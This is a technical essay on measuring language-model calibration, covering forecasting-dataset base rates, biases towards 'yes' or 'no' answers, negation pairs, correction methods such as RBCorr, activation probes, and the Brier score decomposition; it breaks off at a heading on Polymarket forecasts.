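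The models' average forecasts on these questions ranged from 0.37 to 0.42, which implies an ECE of at least 0.08 to 0.13. Bosse and colleagues interpret the difference as a bias towards "yes". That may be right, but the two-answer model, which has no such bias, would still average 0.425 on this set. The forecasting prompt included instructions to consider how often similar events had happened and to put extra weight on the status quo, but it didn't include the share of questions that would resolve "yes".

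Question templates can also determine the base rate. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, point out that 3,220 of the 6,402 questions in a table for the benchmark ForecastBench come from one database of armed conflict and follow two templates. In one template, the question is whether a type of event will be more than ten times as frequent as its recent average, and the answer is presumably nearly always "no".

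#### Selection by resolution

Evaluators can only score questions that have been resolved, and this can greatly change the base rate. Suppose 100 questions written in 2025 ask whether various events will happen before 2036, and half of them will. By the end of 2026, the only resolved questions are those whose event has already happened, so all their answers are "yes". A forecaster who correctly gave each event a probability of 0.5 would seem underconfident by 0.5.

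Selection can also favour "no". In an example from Paleka and colleagues, a question written in 2021 asks whether Queen Elizabeth will live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so an evaluation held in 2025 could include the question only if the answer was already "no". A model that knows the evaluation date can infer the answer without forecasting.

Paleka and colleagues looked for this problem in published datasets. In one by Halawi and colleagues, at least 3.8% of the questions had resolved early, so answering them required no forecasting. In another, by Tao and colleagues, at least 10% were trivial for anyone who knew that they had resolved by August 2024. Both lower bounds are small compared with what Paleka and colleagues found in questions written from news reports.

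News reports mostly cover things that happened, so an evaluator who writes questions from them afterwards gets too many that resolve "yes". The questions also tend to be suspiciously specific. One in a dataset by Dai and colleagues asks whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which hardly anyone would think to ask unless it had happened. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of that dataset is too specific in this way, but they call this judgment subjective.

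They also tested how well a model can predict the answers from the wording of the questions alone. They trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on some of the questions and tested it on later ones, without giving it any news. It got about 80% right on the dataset by Dai and colleagues. The paper is inconsistent about whether these questions were yes/no or had four options, but the result is far above chance either way (50% or 25%). On questions from Metaculus and from Manifold, a prediction market with play money, it got 55% and 59% right, where guessing gives 50%.

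Starting from news articles doesn't by itself make most answers "yes". Bosse and colleagues drew mostly on news articles but wrote their questions before the outcomes were known, and 70.6% resolved "no". Writing questions afterwards also misses some that would have been reasonable at the time. For example, if a company closes in early 2025, few later articles mention it, so nobody generates a question about its revenue that autumn.

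The simplest way to avoid selection by resolution is to include only questions for which every possible answer could be verified by the evaluation date. This removes most long-range questions, so the score measures short-range forecasting.

#### Leaked and linked outcomes

Even a well-selected question doesn't test forecasting if the model can find the answer. The model's credences may then be well calibrated, but they reflect recall. Paleka and colleagues searched for the winner of the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize and restricted the results to the first nine months of that year. One result was dated January but mentioned the prize, which was announced in October. Published training cutoff dates are also unreliable, so Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a margin of a few months or using only events after the model's release.

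Outcomes can also depend on each other. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a hidden coin toss that decides whether all later tosses land heads with probability 2/3 or 1/3. A forecaster who can't see the hidden coin should say 0.5 every time. But in any one series, about 67% or 33% of the tosses will be heads, so the ECE will be about 0.17 however long the series is. An election can have the same effect on a year of political questions. The base rate of a forecasting set therefore depends partly on luck. Adding more questions from the same period doesn't remove that luck, but using several separate periods helps.

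### Five ways to set the share

The easiest way to balance a set is to remove statements with the more common label at random. In the set by Bosse and colleagues, 436 questions resolved "yes" and 1,058 "no", so balancing it would mean discarding 622 "no" questions. Random removal preserves label shift, meaning that it changes the share of true statements without systematically changing the mix of statements within each label. Removing the questions that look least interesting would change that mix, because those are probably the easy ones.

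**Adding denials.** An evaluator can ask about both each statement and its denial, which makes exactly half of the set true. This doubles the number of queries without adding independent facts, and it can hide a base-rate artifact completely. In the example with 1,000 statements, of which 200 are true, the two-answer model gives 0.8 to 320 of the originals, of which 160 are true. If it gives each denial one minus the credence of the original, it also gives 0.8 to the denials of the other 680, of which 640 are true. Then 800 of the 1,000 sentences with a credence of 0.8 are true, so the ECE is zero, compared with 0.192 for the originals alone. The errors cancel just as they do in confidence ECE. Li and colleagues also found that real models don't always give complementary answers, so the denials partly test how well a model handles negation.

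Matching the share of true statements to the share found in use is the right choice if the aim is to find out whether a particular group of users can rely on the model's probabilities. It takes a lot of labeling when either true or false statements are rare. If only 2% of the claims in use are true, an evaluator who wants 200 true ones has to label about 10,000. The result also goes out of date when the mix of claims changes.

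**Testing at several base rates.** An evaluator can resample one set of answers to vary the share of true statements, with almost no extra computation. The ECE of the two-answer model is 0.256 when 10% of the statements are true, 0.128 at 30% and zero at 50%, and it rises symmetrically above 50%.

Srey and colleagues did this but obtained credences differently. They compared how probable a statement's text was after an introduction describing a factual statement and after one describing a non-factual statement. They treated the difference between the two log-probabilities as the evidence and added the log-odds of the base rate. When the formula assumed that half the statements were true, the ECE was about 0.1 on balanced data and rose to 0.4 as they varied the share of false statements between 10% and 90%. Using the actual share lowered the ECE to as little as 0.04 and didn't change the AUROC.

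This shows how much the assumed base rate can matter, but a model that can't tell true statements from false ones could improve as much. If it always answered 0.5, it would also have an ECE of 0.4 when 10% of statements are true, and the same correction would bring it to zero. On balanced data, the method's average Brier score was 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 that this constant answer would get. An evaluator who reports ECE at several base rates should therefore also report AUROC.

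**Stating the base rate in the prompt** gives the model the information it needs, so any remaining calibration gap is easier to count as a fault. *OptimismBench* (2026) includes items that state the relevant rate, such as that an investor funds 10% of proposals, and the expected answer is that number. The forecasting prompt in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) instructs the model to "pick the base rate" if it can't answer, but doesn't give that rate.

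Telling a model what share of the statements is true can have side effects. Igoe and colleagues told their models to use a prior of 0.5, which was the actual share of supported hypotheses. Calibration improved modestly, but the models became worse at telling supported hypotheses from unsupported ones. Correctly adjusting for the prior would not have changed how the models ranked the hypotheses by probability, so the instruction must have changed more than the prior.

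The model may also just repeat the stated base rate. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) proves that, on the calibration measures known at the time, always predicting the base rate gives an error no higher than informative predictions do. Running the test with and without the stated rate and comparing the AUROCs would show whether the model is repeating it.

For most evaluations, a sensible default is to collect true and false statements at their natural rate, ask the model about each one once, and calculate the score for both a balanced mixture and the mixture expected in use. A second run with the base rate in the prompt shows whether the model can use it.

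### Matching true and false items

None of these choices helps if something other than truth distinguishes the true statements from the false ones. If the true statements come from an encyclopedia and the false ones from a language model, length or style may be enough to tell them apart. Likewise, if 80% of the statements about sport are true but only 20% of those about chemistry are, a probe can score well by identifying the topic.

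One check is to hide the information that is supposed to determine the answer. Igoe and colleagues asked about each hypothesis without showing any experimental results. On the genetics questions, a classifier they had trained gave the correct label an average probability of 0.729 without the results, and seeing them added only 0.05. On questions about which genes cancer cells need to grow, the same classifier's average was near 0.5 without the results, and seeing them added 0.18. They attribute the higher starting probability on the genetics questions to genetic variants that tend to be inherited together, which made some of the hypotheses predictable from others.

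Plain factual statements come with no evidence to hide, so the evaluator can instead train a small text classifier on part of the set, as Paleka and colleagues did, and see whether it predicts the labels of the rest. The classifier should be weak, since a model with broad knowledge could predict the labels from the facts themselves. Comparing the lengths and topics of true and false items takes a few minutes and catches the most obvious differences.

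Rarity is harder to control for. In the data of Srey and colleagues, ranking English statements by their probability as text separated true from false with an AUROC of 0.725, compared with 0.618 for asking the model whether they were true. This may reflect knowledge, because true sentences appear more often in training text, but the false statements may also contain rarer words.

Swapping details between true statements removes most of this ambiguity. For example, swapping the capitals in "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" gives "Ottawa is the capital of Australia" and "Canberra is the capital of Canada". Every name then appears once in a true statement and once in a false one, and the two groups have the same total length. However, few people would confuse these capitals, so the false statements may be easier to judge than those a model is given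 in use.

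## Separating belief from a preference for "yes" or "no"

Matching the true and false items removes clues from the statements, but the question can also influence the answer. On a single test set, a bias towards answering "yes" can look the same as a correct sense of the base rate.

Suppose the two-answer model has a constant bias towards "yes" that adds 0.847 to all its log-odds. It now answers 0.903 where it used to answer 0.8, and 0.368 where it used to answer 0.2. An evaluator tests it on 1,000 statements, of which 700 are true. The model gives 0.903 to 560 true statements and 60 false ones, and 0.368 to 140 true statements and 240 false ones. Since 560/620 is 0.903 and 140/380 is 0.368, the ECE is zero despite the bias.

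The match is exact because the pull of 0.847 is the log-odds of 0.7, which is the shift this base rate requires. A second model that had no pull but used a base rate of 70% true statements would give the same answers, so no analysis of these 1,000 answers could distinguish the two models.

The two models give different answers on the denials of the same statements, only 300 of which are true. The yes-biased model distinguishes true from false as well as before, but its bias still raises its probabilities. It gives 0.903 to 380 denials, of which 240 (63%) are true, and 0.368 to 620 denials, of which 60 (10%) are true. The informed model adjusts for most denials being false by lowering its log-odds by 0.847, so it stays calibrated.

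| | Answers to statements | ECE | Answers to denials | ECE | Sum for each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-biased model | 0.903 or 0.368 | 0 | 0.903 or 0.368 | 0.27 | 1.27 |
| Informed model | 0.903 or 0.368 | 0 | 0.632 or 0.097 | 0 | 1 |

A negation pair also gives the size of the pull toward "yes". When the yes-biased model answers 0.903 and 0.368, its log-odds are 2.234 and −0.539. Half their sum, 0.847, is the pull. Half their difference, 1.386, is the log-odds of 0.8, the credence without the pull. The informed model's log-odds are 2.234 and −2.234, so its pull is zero and its credence stays at 0.903. The calculation removes a preference for "yes" and keeps a belief about the base rate, but it's exact only if the pull is equally strong in both questions.

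An evaluator who records only the words "yes" and "no" could miss this bias. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a study of when models decide to act, sets out the standard formulas for separating the ability to discriminate from a preference for one answer:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

H is the share of true statements that get a "yes", F is the share of false statements that get a "yes", and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination. The criterion, c, is zero for a model with no preference, negative for one that favours "yes" and positive for one that favours "no". If the yes-biased model answers "yes" whenever its credence is above 0.5, H is 0.8 and F is 0.2, as they were without the pull, so c is zero even though every credence is too high for a balanced set. A pull above 1.386 would turn every answer into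 "yes".

*Represented but misread* (2026) finds that changing the prompt shifts the criterion (c) and leaves discrimination (d′) roughly unchanged. Reversing the answer options changed c by 0.78 on average and d′ by only 0.16. Merely including a sentence about the base rate changed c by 0.42 and d′ by 0.13. Part of the difference between runs with and without a stated base rate may therefore come from the presence of the sentence, not the rate it states. Comparing two runs that state different rates avoids this problem.

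### Huang's crossed design

A negation pair can show that a model is biased toward one answer, but not which feature of that answer causes the bias. In an ordinary yes/no question, "yes" is usually both the affirmative verdict and the option printed first. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) varies the word, the verdict and the position separately. Its questions concern 20 moral dilemmas with no agreed answers, so it measures consistency rather than calibration.

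The design starts with a reference measure of each model's stance that doesn't use a yes/no question. Each model rated the two possible courses of action in a dilemma on numerical scales, in 24 versions that differed in range, direction and wording. The model's stance is the difference between the two ratings.

The next test reverses the polarity of the question. The model answers "Do you approve?" and, in a separate conversation, "Do you oppose?", with the rest of the text unchanged. A consistent model gives opposite answers. The flip contrast is the probability that the model supports the action when "yes" expresses support, minus the probability when "no" expresses support. It is zero for a model with no preference for either word and −1 for one that always answers "no".

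The third step reverses the printed order, from "yes or no" to "no or yes". For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning, the flip contrast was −0.91 with "yes" first, and the published components imply −0.49 with "no" first. The average, −0.70, is the effect of the word, and half the difference, −0.21, is the effect of its position. The model favored "no" and whichever option came last, so the two effects added up when "no" was last and partly cancelled when it was first.

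However, a preference for "yes" could still be a preference for the word or for the affirmative verdict. The last step separates these by having the model answer with letters, for example "A" for yes and "B" for no. The question's polarity, the meaning of the letters and their printed order vary independently, which gives eight versions of each question. Averaging over them cancels the effects of letter, position and stance, and leaves the preference for giving an affirmative verdict regardless of the question or the letter, which Huang calls verdict attachment.

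| Model, without extended reasoning | Flip contrast | Word | Position | Verdict attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

The full experiment covered ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in 23 configurations, with 1,353,104 calls. All 23 configurations showed at least one pull whose 95% interval excluded zero, and 20 still did after correcting for the number of comparisons and leaving out effects below 0.05. The main analysis uses only 18 dilemmas, so the results are less precise than the number of calls suggests. For Sonnet 4.5, only 43% of the complete sets of yes/no answers were usable.

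GPT-5.6-Luna would pass a simple flip test, yet it has the largest verdict attachment in the study. Sonnet 5 shows the same pattern, with attachments of 0.26 and 0.32 in its two configurations and flip contrasts of 0.07 and 0.12. Huang concludes that a flip test cannot expose this kind of bias. This is a little puzzling, because a model that prefers the affirmative verdict should answer "yes" to both "approve" and "oppose", which would raise the flip contrast. Either a bias towards the word "no" offsets the preference, or the preference appears mainly when letters replace words.

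A further experiment makes the second explanation more plausible, or at least shows how much the result depends on wording. Huang rewrote the whole question, rather than just one verb, so that "yes" supported the opposite course of action. Luna's verdict attachment then fell to between 0.07 and 0.13, with intervals that included zero, and Luna showed a pull of −0.29 towards the word "no". Repeating identical prompts changed Luna's average stance by only 0.001, so noise is an unlikely explanation. The 0.42 figure therefore describes Luna's response to one way of asking the question and may not apply to true/false statements.

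#### Bias near the point of indecision

The pulls most affected dilemmas where the model had no clear preference. The same happens with factual statements if the pull is constant in log-odds, because such a shift barely moves credences near 0 or 1. A test made of easy statements can therefore hide a strong bias.

Huang fitted a curve to distinguish a weak pull towards a word from a pull that didn't show because the dilemmas were too easy for the model. One parameter measures the strength of the pull, and the other measures how sharply the model's answers change as its stance changes. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning had little or no pull, even though 17 of the 18 dilemmas were close calls for it. Only three were close calls for Gemini 3 Flash, and the fitted curve suggested that it had two sizeable pulls that its decisive answers didn't reveal.

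Longer reasoning weakened some pulls. In Sonnet 4.5, it moved the flip contrast 0.70 closer to zero. In Luna, verdict attachment fell from 0.42 to 0.32 and then 0.22 as the reasoning setting increased, but the flip contrast stayed between −0.07 and −0.09, so measuring only the flip contrast would have missed the improvement. The reasoning setting does not reliably show how much a model reasons. At low effort, Sonnet 4.6 used no reasoning tokens in 96.5% of calls.

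#### Asking for an answer in free text

Another option is to remove the answer code. Huang asked models to state their decisions in their own words, and two other models classified the replies. Both classifiers found a clear decision in 97.5% of 23,035 replies and never assigned opposite decisions to the same reply. Across configurations, the median correlation between the decisions and the numerical ratings was 0.87.

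A calibration test needs a probability, but a free-text reply gives only a verdict. An evaluator could ask the same question many times and count the verdicts, but this takes more compute and measures how much the model's verdicts vary. If a model always replied that a statement is probably true, this method would assign it a credence of 1, unless the classifier also recorded the "probably".

### Which way models lean

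People tend to agree with survey questions regardless of their content, and Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether models do too. The questions mostly concern legal texts. In the neutral version, the model chooses between two options, such as "valid" and "void". Other versions turn the first option into a yes/no question, such as "Is this clause valid?" On 3,394 English questions, all five models answered "no" in the yes/no version more often than they chose the second option in the neutral version. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, chose the second option 479 times but answered "no" 1,391 times. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish.

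Braun also asked models whether they disagreed that a clause was valid, so "no" meant "valid". Four of the five still answered "no" more often than they had chosen the second option in the neutral version. Braun concludes that models favour the word "no", whether it means agreement or disagreement.

This comparison doesn't support the conclusion well. In the disagreement version, "no" corresponds to the first option, which Llama 3.1 8B chose 2,915 times in the neutral version, but it answered "no" only 1,390 times. All five models answered "no" in the disagreement version less often than they chose the first option in the neutral version. Every model also gave answers equivalent to the second option more often in every reworded version. This fits a preference for the negative verdict better than a preference for the word "no". It could also be an effect of the neutral version, which nearly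 always printed the first option first. These models clearly lean towards "no" in ordinary English yes/no questions, but the cause is unclear.

Other models have the opposite preference. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on inferences with words like "probably" and "might". In a typical item, the model is told that someone will probably be at a party and asked whether it is true that they might be there. Some inferences are valid and others are not, and each appears in both an affirmative and a negated question, so "yes" is correct for valid inferences in affirmative questions and for invalid ones in negated questions.

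Hasan and colleagues calculate accuracy separately for the items where "yes" is correct and those where "no" is correct. The first accuracy minus the second is the model's bias, which ranged from −0.66 for Gemma 4 E2B, a small model that leans towards "no", to +0.84 for Qwen3 0.6B, which leans towards "yes". The lower of the two accuracies is the "competence floor". A model that always gives the same answer has a floor of zero, and one that guesses at random has a floor of 0.5.

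Only nine of the 29 models had a floor above 0.5, and the highest was 0.675. Qwen3 0.6B had an overall accuracy of 54.8% but a floor of 0.095, because it nearly always answered "yes". The floor is easy to calculate and, under label shift, doesn't depend on the mix of correct answers. But it can't detect a pull that leaves credences on the same side of 0.5. For example, the two-answer model has a floor of 0.8 with or without its pull of 0.847.

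A model's lean toward "yes" or "no" can also change from one statement to another. Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, sorted questions by whether the model knew the answer, had it wrong or lacked the relevant knowledge. Models tended to answer "no" when they lacked the knowledge. Subtracting a single constant can't correct this bias, because a constant that fixed the answers about unfamiliar statements would distort the answers about familiar ones.

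A model's preference for one answer may depend on whether the labels are "yes" and "no" or "true" and "false". In *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, Guo and Yuan (2026) gave five models of 8 to 9 billion parameters a few labelled examples and tested 20 pairs of label words. With eight examples, Qwen3.5 9B answered "yes" every time when the labels were "yes" and "no", but was close to balanced with "true" and "false". Another model, iLLaDA, was balanced with "yes" and "no" but always answered "false" when the labels were "true" and "false". A constant answer scores about 50% on a balanced set, so accuracy alone could not distinguish these models from ones that guess at random.

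### Subtracting the pull

When the evaluator can see token probabilities, the simplest correction is contextual calibration, which Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2021. The evaluator replaces the statement with an empty string, a mask marker or "N/A", and records how the model divides its probability between the answers. In a yes/no test, the correction amounts to subtracting the log-odds of "yes" on this empty question from the log-odds on every real one. If the yes-biased model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 on "N/A", the method subtracts 0.847 and recovers the original probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2.

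The informed model might also answer 0.7 to "N/A", because it has learned that 70% of the statements are true. The correction would then remove a correct belief and, on the set with 70% true statements, turn a perfectly calibrated model into one with an ECE of 0.13. The empty question can't distinguish a preference for a word from an estimate of the base rate, and it is also unlike the other questions in the test.

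Contextual calibration often fails in practice. Guo and Yuan examined 45 cases in which a model gave nearly the same answer whatever the question, and contextual calibration fixed only 16 of them. Subtracting the average log-odds over the whole batch of test questions balanced the answers in all 45 cases and restored accuracy in 36. In the other nine, the answers contained no usable information after the preference for one answer was removed.

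Subtracting the batch average works on balanced data but fails at other base rates. On the set with 70% true statements, the yes-biased model's log-odds average 1.18. The pull toward "yes" accounts for only 0.847 of this, and the rest arises because most of the statements are true. Subtracting the full 1.18 gives credences of 0.74 and 0.15, which are wrong for this set and too low even for a balanced one.

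*RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) avoids this problem by averaging over a small labelled set in which "yes" is correct for half the questions and "no" for the other half. It records the average log-probability of "yes" and of "no" on this set, then subtracts each average from the matching log-probability for every other question. For the yes-biased model, half of the log-odds on a balanced set are 2.234 and half are −0.539. Subtracting their average, 0.847, recovers the probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 exactly. About 100 labelled questions were enough for stable results.

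The method was tested on 12 open models, which leaned moderately towards "no" on the yes/no questions. The largest gain was for Llama 3.1 8B before instruction tuning, on a reading test called bAbI. The model gave the same answer to 91% of the questions and got 59.0% right. The three methods had very different effects on its accuracy.

| Correction | Accuracy on bAbI |
|---|---|
| None | 59.0% |
| Contextual calibration | 70.8% |
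| Batch average | 85.5% |
| RBCorr | 87.9% |

Each of these corrections shifts the model's log-odds by a constant, which leaves the ranking of the questions unchanged. The model could already separate most of the questions whose correct answer was "yes" from the others, and only its threshold was wrong. Instruction-tuned models gained much less. On the same test, the tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 86.6% to 88.7%, and on a set about the properties of objects it didn't improve.

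The correction has to be measured again for each model, prompt and dataset. Bhatt and Ivanova counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the gain in accuracy and the reduction in bias. By this standard, corrections transferred between models or between prompts in only 10% of cases, and between datasets in 22%. The method also requires labels and token probabilities, so it can't be applied to a closed model that returns only text.

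They report accuracy and the balance of answers, not calibration. Even a perfect correction leaves the credences suited to a set in which half the statements are true. To use the corrected credences on a set with 70% true statements, an evaluator has to add 0.847, the log-odds of 70%, back to their log-odds. For the yes-biased model, this restores the original answers, but the adjustment now comes from a known base rate and would be subtracted for the denials. Calculating how much of a constant error comes from the pull toward "yes" or "no" and how much from the base rate requires labels as well as negation pairs.

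A correction for changed class frequencies may accidentally remove part of a model's preference for "yes" or "no". Iqbal and colleagues simulated response bias by multiplying the probability of each class by a random constant. They then corrected for a new mix of classes, once starting from the true original frequencies and once from the model's average predictions. Using the average predictions gave a slightly lower error, 0.077 compared with 0.083, which makes sense because these predictions include the bias and dividing by them removes some of it.

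### Classifiers trained on activations

A probe that reads credences from a model's activations doesn't have to choose between "yes" and "no", but its credences still depend on the base rate of the data used to fit it. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a common procedure in which researchers train a probe that produces raw scores, then fit a logistic regression on a separate labelled set to convert the scores into probabilities. If the regression's constant term is unpenalised, the average probability on that set equals the share of statements labelled true. For example, if 70% of the statements are labelled true, the probabilities average 0.7.

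Suppose a probe separates true from false statements as well as the two-answer model does. It gives true statements 0.8 and false ones 0.2 when fitted on a balanced set, but 0.903 and 0.368 when fitted on a set with 70% true statements. These are the same values the yes-biased model gives. If the probe also works on denials, its credences for a statement and its denial sum to 1.27, although no answer word was involved. A sum above 1 therefore can't show that the language model prefers "yes".

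One simple remedy is to fit the probabilities on statements together with their denials, which makes the base rate one half. Another is to apply the log-odds shift from the fitting set's base rate to the test set's. This assumes label shift, meaning that the share of true statements differs between the sets but the distribution of statements within each label doesn't. Reports of a probe's calibration should state the base rates of both the fitting set and the test set.

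*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tests probes on medical answers written in several styles. The probes ranked correct answers above incorrect ones, but their raw probabilities had an average ECE of 0.341. Fitting a slope and a constant to the scores reduced this to 0.135, which is still far from calibrated. For one language model, the best threshold for separating correct from incorrect answers ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the style. A constant fitted on one kind of text may therefore be badly wrong for another, even when the base rate is the same.

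### When the model misreads the denial

Methods that use negation pairs assume that the model understands the denial. If it doesn't, its credences in a statement and its denial can fail to sum to 1 even when it has no preference for "yes" or "no". Suppose the two-answer model overlooks the word "not". It then gives the statement and its denial the same credence, so the pair sums to 1.6 if the model accepts the statement and 0.4 if it rejects it. On a balanced set these sums average 1, so an evaluator who looked only at the average would miss the problem.

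Comparing a model's credences in statements and their denials can help show whether it favours "yes" or overlooks negations. If it has a constant pull towards "yes", each pair of credences adds up to more than 1, and the denial's credence still falls as the statement's rises. If it overlooks negations, the sums fall on both sides of 1 and the two credences rise and fall together. The average absolute gap of 0.293 that Li and colleagues found for Qwen's token probabilities doesn't by itself show which of these is happening.

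Hasan and colleagues found that accuracy depended heavily on how a question was negated. Across all models, accuracy was 52.3% for questions that used "incorrect" or "invalid" and 33.6% for the same questions with "not correct" or "not valid". For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 78.5% and 17.5%. Accuracy was 29.2% for questions beginning "Does it not follow that", compared with 49 to 58% for the other main negated forms.

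Some "yes" answers to negated questions may not be mistakes. In everyday English, people usually ask "Is it not correct that Canberra is the capital?" to invite agreement, so "yes" means that Canberra is the capital. Sonnet's share of "yes" answers rose from 23.5% to 84.5% with this wording, which fits that reading. An evaluator who took the question literally, as asking whether the statement is false, would record a strong bias towards "yes".

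Some of the benchmark's labels also seem doubtful. One item states that someone might be at a party and asks whether it is false that they will probably be there. Hasan and colleagues count "yes" as correct because "probably" doesn't follow from "might". But a conclusion that doesn't follow can still be true, so "no" is a reasonable answer both to this question and to its affirmative version.

This may explain much of the apparent bias in the strongest models. Gemma 4 31B had a bias of −0.20, but on affirmative questions it was right for 97.7% of valid inferences and 98.0% of invalid ones, so it showed almost no preference for either answer there. It did poorly only on negated questions about invalid inferences, where it was right 37.2% of the time. When it was asked whether drawing the conclusion was "valid" or "invalid", which removes the ambiguity, its accuracy rounded to 100%. The small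 models' biases are more convincing because they also appear in the affirmative questions. On those, Qwen3 0.6B was right for 99.7% of valid inferences and 3.0% of invalid ones.

For a true/false test, "Is it false that Canberra is the capital of Australia?" is a safer denial than a question with "not". It also helps to include denials of facts that the model certainly knows, such as "It is false that Paris is the capital of France". If the model gives that statement a high credence, it has probably misread the question, and its answers to the other pairs can't be used to estimate a preference for "yes" or "no".

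## Scores and baselines for unbalanced labels

When few of the statements are true, a model can score well on some measures without knowing anything about the statements. Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 statements, of which 100 are true, and compares three sets of credences. The first is 0.1 for every statement. The second comes from the two-answer model, which answers 0.8 or 0.2. The third is the second after the log-odds shift from a base rate of 50% to one of 10%, which turns 0.8 into 0.308 and 0.2 into 0.027.

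| Credences | ECE | Brier score | Log score | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.1 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.325 | 0.5 | 90% |
| Two-answer model | 0.256 | 0.160 | 0.500 | 0.8 | 80% |
| Two-answer model, shifted | 0 | 0.075 | 0.252 | 0.8 | 90% |

The log score is the average of −log(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the correct label, so lower is better. Both the log score and the Brier score are proper scoring rules, which means forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they actually believe.

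The constant answer beats the unshifted model on every measure except AUROC, even though it gives every statement the same credence. After the shift, the model has the best Brier and log scores. Its AUROC doesn't change, and its ECE is the same as the constant's. Its accuracy also matches the constant's, because both shifted credences are below 0.5 and so the model answers "false" every time, as the constant does.

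Paleka and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which one of 100 cardinals will become pope and forecasters estimate each cardinal's chance. A forecaster who gives everyone 1% has an ECE of zero. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the other 95. The second forecast is more useful, but its ECE is about 0.01. It would have been about 0.01 whoever won, because the forecast implies an average of 0.5 popes among the front-runners, and the actual number can only be 0 or 1. The Brier score, where lower is better, ranks the second forecaster ahead, at 0.0085 compared with 0.0099 for the first.

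### Splitting the Brier score

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts, which show why a forecast scores as it does. Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, derive the split as follows. Group the statements by credence, and let f be the share of true statements among those with credence p. The mean squared error in that group is (p − f)² + f(1 − f). The first term is the squared calibration gap. The second, averaged over all groups, equals π(1 − π) minus the variance of f between groups. Therefore

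Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability is the average of (p − f)². Despite the name, lower is better.
- Resolution is the average of (f − π)², which is large when the model sorts statements into groups with very different shares of true ones.
- Uncertainty is π(1 − π), which depends only on the labels.

| | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
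| Two-answer model, 50% true | 0 | 0.090 | 0.250 | 0.160 |
| Two-answer model, 10% true | 0.085 | 0.015 | 0.090 | 0.160 |
| Two-answer model, 10% true, shifted | 0 | 0.015 | 0.090 | 0.075 |

The first two rows have the same Brier score, although the model is perfectly calibrated in one and badly calibrated in the other. Prati and Johari write the Brier score as πα + (1 − π)β, where π is the base rate, α is the mean squared error on true statements and β is the mean squared error on false ones. For the two-answer model, α and β are both 0.16, so its Brier score does not depend on the base rate. An evaluator who concluded from the equal scores that calibration had carried over would be wrong.

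All three terms generally change with the base rate. Reliability can be zero at two different base rates only if the model gives a credence of 1 to every true statement and 0 to every false one.

If every credence in a real dataset is different, each group contains one statement, so f is always 0 or 1 and reliability equals the whole Brier score. Evaluators usually avoid this by binning, but the three terms then add up to the Brier score of the binned credences, which can be higher or lower than that of the original credences. Another option is isotonic regression, which needs no bins. It fits the best curve that never falls as the credence rises, so it counts some errors as poor resolution if the true curve falls anywhere. Resolution also ignores direction, so a model that gave 0 to every true statement and 1 to every false one would have the highest possible resolution and a reliability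 term of 1.

### The base-rate baseline

Uncertainty is also the score of a forecaster who always answers with the base rate, so it is a natural baseline. The Brier skill score measures the improvement on it:

Skill = 1 − Brier score / (π(1 − π)) = (resolution − reliability) / uncertainty

A skill of 1 is perfect, and a skill of 0 is no better than the constant answer. The two-answer model has a skill of 0.36 on a balanced set. On the set with 10% true statements, its skill is −0.78 before the log-odds shift and 0.17 after it. The negative value is slightly unfair to a model that is given one statement at a time, because the baseline uses the base rate, which isn't available to such a model. Skill is therefore worth calculating both before and after the shift. Even after the shift, skill isn't comparable across base rates, because this model scores 0.36 on one set and 0.17 on the other although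 it separates true from false statements equally well on both.

Many papers use 0.25 as the Brier score for chance. Always answering 0.5 gets this score whatever the labels are, but 0.5 is the best constant answer only when half the statements are true. Always answering the base rate scores 0.16 when 20% are true and 0.09 when 10% are. *Impact of class imbalance on chest x-ray classifiers* (2021) points out that with one positive case in 100, a dummy model that always answers zero has a Brier score of 0.01.

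*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) warns that raw Brier scores can mislead without a baseline, but gives 0.25 as the expected score of a pure random guess. In fact, the expected score is 0.5 for choosing 0 or 1 by coin toss, and a third for choosing a random number between 0 and 1. More importantly, the test includes events with many competing outcomes, such as which team will win the NBA title. Answering 1/30 for each of the 30 teams scores 0.032, so almost any forecast would look good against 0.25.

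Their main baseline is the price on a prediction market, which is much harder to beat than the base rate. On 1,367 events, the market had a Brier score of 0.187 and GPT-5 had 0.184, each with a 95% interval of about ±0.006. The models saw recent market prices before they answered, so matching the market is weak evidence of independent skill. The models' ranking also depends on the score. Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest ECE of the five models they highlight, at 0.041, but only the third-best Brier score. Llama 4 Scout had a lower ECE than Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.060 against 0.067) but a clearly worse Brier score (0.219 against 0.197).

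#### Forecasts on Polymarket

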